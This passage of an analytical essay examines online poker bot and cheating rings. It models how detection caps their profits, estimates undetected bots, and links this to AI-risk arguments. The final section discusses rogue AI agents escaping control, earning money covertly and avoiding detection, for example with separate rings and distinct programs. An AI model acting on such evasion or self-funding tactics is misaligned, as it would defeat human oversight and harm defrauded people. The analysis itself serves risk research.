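| BF Corp | Among the strongest programs of its day | Partners, investors, hundreds of account holders | Unknown; $10 million a year in sales at one point | More than a decade, in several forms | Players, later a reporter | Detection software |
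| Leaked ring, 2020 | Unknown | Bought identities, staff | $3 million, plus $675,000 in rakeback | 60,000 sessions | Whoever leaked the records | Not reported |
| Fedor Kruse, 2020 | A solver's | Stored solutions, backers | $90,000 | Less than a year | Housemates, then backers | 40 bans at GGPoker, without names |
| QQPK, 2026 | Unknown | Thousands of accounts | Unknown | At least three months | Forum players and an analyst | 724 bans, $300,000 promised |
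| Card-watching malware, 2026 | Little needed | Tampered software updates | $1.5 million to $4 million | Up to two years | Players and a coach | Bans and some refunds |

Strength of play explains little of the difference in winnings. The Svenska Spel bot, whose makers said it played worse than they did, won about as much in a year as the malware attacker did by the lowest estimate, even though he could see his victims' cards. The comparison is rough because the stakes and the number of opponents differed. The superusers at UltimateBet took the largest sum in any of these poker scandals. ABA Journal's *Lawyer Poker Pros Helped Solve Online Betting Scandals* puts that case at $20 million.

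None of the operations ran on strategy alone. Even Kruse, who allegedly needed only one identity, had backers.

Outsiders were the first to report a problem in most of these cases, though that partly reflects which cases become public. When a site catches a bot itself, it usually discloses it only as part of a total.

A ban also hurt some operators far more than others. In *Poker Bot Q&A, Round 1*, Mazur (2009) said PokerStars had never reopened his account because the site would be risking too much. A BF Corp partner with hundreds of accounts could lose one and carry on.

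### The case that better play makes money

Bans have not stopped people from running bots. Sites were using software to detect bots by 2015, but the ring whose records leaked in 2020 had still played on 50 sites. When a site closes an account, the owner loses the account and any money in it but keeps the program. BF Corp's programmers responded to the sites' defences by adding realistic mouse movements, chat messages and varying decision times, according to Card Player.

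Bot owners also seem to withdraw much of the money before anyone acts. UKNIP's *Will AI Help or Hurt Poker Players* reports that 888poker paid $250,000 directly to players in cases where the cheats had already withdrawn the money. If that was part of the $362,893 that 888poker refunded in 2023, the site had recovered only about $113,000 of the total, or 31%, from the cheats.

Operators' claims of success against bots have not always held up well. By 2020 Americas Cardroom was making players prove they were human and had changed its table graphics to make them harder for bots to read. The company's *Poker Bots in 2020* claims that most commercial bot companies then stopped targeting the site. Four years later a forum user alleged that a bot farm had taken nearly $10 million there, though the company says it cleared more than half of the accounts.

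Warnings do not always lead to action. According to Richards, two sites had heard about the suspicious account in the malware case, but he reports a ban and refunds at only one.

If this reading is right, a bot owner can treat bans as an ordinary expense and keep expanding as long as each account earns more than it costs.

### The case for a ceiling

The known operations are small compared with online poker as a whole. BF Corp had a strong program and more than a decade to expand, yet its best reported income was about 0.3% of what poker sites earn in a year. The founders' switch to selling the program also suggests they could not keep increasing their own winnings.

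In the earlier model of bots and people, adding more bots eventually reduces the bots' total profit, and the profit falls further when people leave. The presenter of Bloomberg's podcast said players were "leaving in droves", but he gave no figures.

Operators may also be catching bots before they win much. Partypoker closed 291 fraudulent accounts in 2024 and returned $71,771 to players, according to UKNIP. That is $247 per account, compared with $2,653 in the April 2019 announcement. Faster detection would explain the drop, but so would more frequent withdrawals by bot owners.

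The malware attacker may be the best example of a cheat who limited himself. He took money from his victims at the tables over months rather than stealing their account balances directly. According to CzechCrunch, the security consultant WolfSec told WIRED that such attackers usually hit every victim at once and empty their cryptocurrency wallets. If a cheat plays below his full strength to avoid notice, the operators' response is already reducing his winnings, even if they never catch him. The malware attacker still won enough to make other players suspicious.

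### The case that the best operations are missing

The public usually learns about a bot because a site banned its owner, somebody leaked his records or a partner talked. Someone who ran a good bot for ten years and then quietly stopped would not appear in the table.

TechRadar interviewed a bot maker known as Matr0x, who works in a group of five and avoids the wider botting community. He said he would keep going even if the game were for play money. Investigators can find very little about a small group that doesn't need to expand.

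The size of the edge matters even more. A superuser who wins 50 bb/100 needs 1,600 hands to be two standard errors above breaking even, while a bot that wins 2 bb/100 needs a million.

David Paredes lost $70,000 at UltimateBet to an account called NioNio. He and another player reviewed hand histories and found that the account won repeatedly and rarely lost. They later found seven other suspicious accounts, ABA Journal reports. The coach Patrick Howard reviewed 32,780 hands before flagging the player at the center of the 2026 malware case, according to *QQPK Poker Bot Claims*. A search for extreme results would miss a bot that wins as much as an ordinary professional.

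So the table may mostly describe people who were greedy, careless or unlucky. If it does, their winnings are a poor guide to what a patient operator can earn.

### What expansion does to an account

The argument between these readings depends partly on how quickly the risk of closure rises as an operation grows. Suppose an account earns $30 a day and has a 1% chance of closure each day. On average it lasts 100 days and grosses:

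100 × $30 = $3,000

If expansion raises the daily chance of losing the account to 3%, the account lasts about 33 days and grosses $1,000. The gross figures do not subtract the cost of the account or any money the site confiscates.

Some accounts will close much sooner than average. An account that costs $500 to open needs 17 days to earn that back. If the daily risk of closure is 1%, 16% of accounts close by then, and if it is 3%, 40% do.

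Adding accounts to a ring can raise the risk of detection because the accounts have so much in common. Patrickson writes that Mazur modelled his bot's clicks on his own so that it would not click the same spot every time. That can make a single account look human, but 20 accounts sharing the same click model would still not look like 20 different people. Accounts that run the same program also play alike, and each new one adds evidence of the pattern.

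Accounts can also match in ways unrelated to the cards. In the leaked ring, many of the email addresses followed a similar pattern and few of the supposed players had social media profiles, according to SEON. The bots also played during office hours. An investigator who confirms that one account is a bot can search the whole site for the same combination of traits. The number of pairs that might reveal a connection rises from 45 with ten accounts to 4,950 with 100.

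Playing on several sites spreads the risk only if the operators don't communicate with each other. Operators did communicate before Americas Cardroom closed Paul Gregg's account.

A simple model can connect these risks to profit. Suppose each account has a 1% chance a day of getting caught by itself, and each time that happens there is a one-in-ten chance that the site finds all the others. In a ring of 21, an account's daily risk is 1% from its own play plus 20 × 0.1% from the other accounts, or 3%. If replacing an account costs $1,000, including the balance the site seizes, the results are:

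| Accounts | Daily risk per account | Average life | Daily winnings | Daily replacement cost | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 days | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| 11 | 2% | 50 days | $330 | $220 | $110 |
| 21 | 3% | 33 days | $630 | $630 | $0 |

With *n* accounts, the daily profit is *n* × (21 − *n*) dollars, which peaks at 10 or 11 accounts. A ring of 21 accounts wins nearly twice as much from other players as a ring of 11, but its owner makes no profit.

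The ceiling depends on how much each account costs to replace and how much it earns. If replacing an account costs only $200, the most profitable size is about 70 accounts, which earn almost $1,000 a day in profit. If each account earns $60 instead of $30, the maximum profit rises from $110 to $650 a day, provided that the higher win rate doesn't attract attention.

An owner can also get around the ceiling by keeping groups of accounts separate. Two unconnected rings, one of 10 accounts and one of 11, would make $220 a day, while a single ring of 21 would make nothing. But each ring would need its own version of the program, its own identities and probably its own staff. BF Corp's franchise had some of these features, but nobody has reported that the founders set it up this way to keep the discovery of one group from exposing the others. Separate rings would also still have to win from the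 same weak players.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Operators' figures do not show how many bots they miss. According to UKNIP, PokerStars claims to detect 95% of cheating before players report it. UKNIP also says that 890 of about 1,240 accounts the system flagged received temporary or permanent bans. But a site can calculate its detection rate only from the cheats it knows about. If it has 1,000 bots and catches 100, 95 of them before anyone complains, it can truthfully report 95% while 900 keep playing.

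Counts from different sites don't answer the question either. UKNIP reports that GGPoker blocked tens of thousands of accounts in 2023 and 2024, while partypoker has closed just over 2,540 since 2018, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference is due to better detection.

Two independent searches of the same site would be much more informative. Biologists use this method to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. For bots, the estimate is:

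total = accounts on list A × accounts on list B / accounts on both

At QQPK, forum players flagged 2,587 accounts and the anonymous analyst named 11,469. If all 2,587 were on the analyst's list, the formula would give a total of 11,469. If only half were, it would give about 22,900, and about half the bots would be missing from the analyst's list. Publishing the overlap would help estimate the total.

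The estimate would still be rough. A bot that plays like a person would probably be missing from both lists, so the true total could be higher. Honest players on either list would inflate the estimate.

An operator could better estimate how many bots it misses by running a few test bots without telling its security team. If the team found five out of 20, the site would probably be missing most bots of that kind. The published figures from PokerStars, partypoker and 888poker do not include such a test.

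The leaked records are the best direct evidence of unseen play. The public learned about the ring only through the leak, although some of the 50 sites may have closed accounts without announcing it. There could easily be other rings whose records never leaked.

How long a ring can stay secret depends on how many people know about it. If each of them has a 2% chance a year of talking, a ring of 30 has a 45% chance of exposure in the first year and a 95% chance within five years. A ring of five has a 10% chance in the first year and a 40% chance within five. So undiscovered rings are more likely to be small groups than companies the size of BF Corp. But BF Corp kept operating after players found out about it, years before Chellel's article.

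The total could still be large. If undetected bots won an amount equal to 1% of the sites' revenue, they would make about $30 million a year. For the other players, this would be like raising the rake from 6 to 6.06 bb/100, which nobody would notice in their results. The record therefore rules out very little about small, careful operations. It is more informative about large ones, because they need many people and leave many similar accounts.

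### Money in arguments about AI risk

Some writers on AI risk treat earning money online as one way an AI system could gain power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom includes economic productivity among the abilities that could help an AI take control, because wealth buys hardware, services and influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with internet access could get money and pay people to act for it.

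METR (2024), an organization that tests AI systems, looked at what might happen if AI agents escaped human control and began copying themselves. It had expected them to struggle to earn enough for more hardware, but changed its mind and found no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. In its example, the agents gain a 5% share of business email compromise, in which criminals use email to trick companies into sending them money, and earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. RepliBench, a set of tests from UK AISI, a British government institute, covers four abilities an AI would need to replicate on its own, including obtaining money or computing power.

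The opposing argument is that growth makes such agents easier to find and shut down. They would also have to spend the money, and stopping them from buying computing power may be easier than preventing every crime that pays for it.

Evidence from poker supports the modest claim that fairly weak software can take money from strangers for months before anyone stops it, as Mazur's bot did with a list of rules. BF Corp kept operating despite bans, complaints and the sites' detection software, which is consistent with METR's view that no single barrier is decisive.

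Assuming that covert winnings are a fixed share of a market is riskier. Five percent of poker sites' revenue would be $150 million a year, 15 times BF Corp's best reported income. At $80 a day per account, bots would need more than 5,000 accounts to win that much, and they would face the problems of shared patterns and disappearing opponents. An estimate based on market share needs to allow for how victims, competitors and investigators respond as the share grows.

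Email fraud differs from poker in ways that favor METR's argument. The fraudster doesn't need the victim to come back, and one payment can be worth more than a bot account earns in a year. But fraudsters still need accounts in somebody's name to receive the money, and copies of one AI agent may write similar messages or move money in similar ways. The poker cases are better evidence about these shared problems than about the number of potential victims.

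An operation can be too small to change a market and still earn enough to buy a useful amount of computing power. BF Corp's $10 million a year was tiny next to the poker industry. If a suitable AI chip rents for $2 an hour, the same sum would pay for about 570 of them running all year.

Every bot in the table was a narrow program that depended on people to find accounts, move money and fix what broke. A general AI system might do some of that work itself. It could leave poker when the games got tougher, recruit people to open accounts as the Svenska Spel group did, or write a different playing program for every ring. In the closure model, using different programs would reduce the chance that one discovery exposes the other rings. No system in the poker record has these abilities, so the record can't show how far they would raise the limit on covert winnings.

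Defenders can use AI too, as they did when Claude helped uncover the 2026 malware. A group called AceGuardian has since released free code that analyzes hands for signs of a superuser, according to PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026). Anyone can inspect or improve the code, but a cheat could also use it to check his own play before the site does. The code also needs hand histories, which GGPoker's ban on tracking software will make harder for outsiders to collect.
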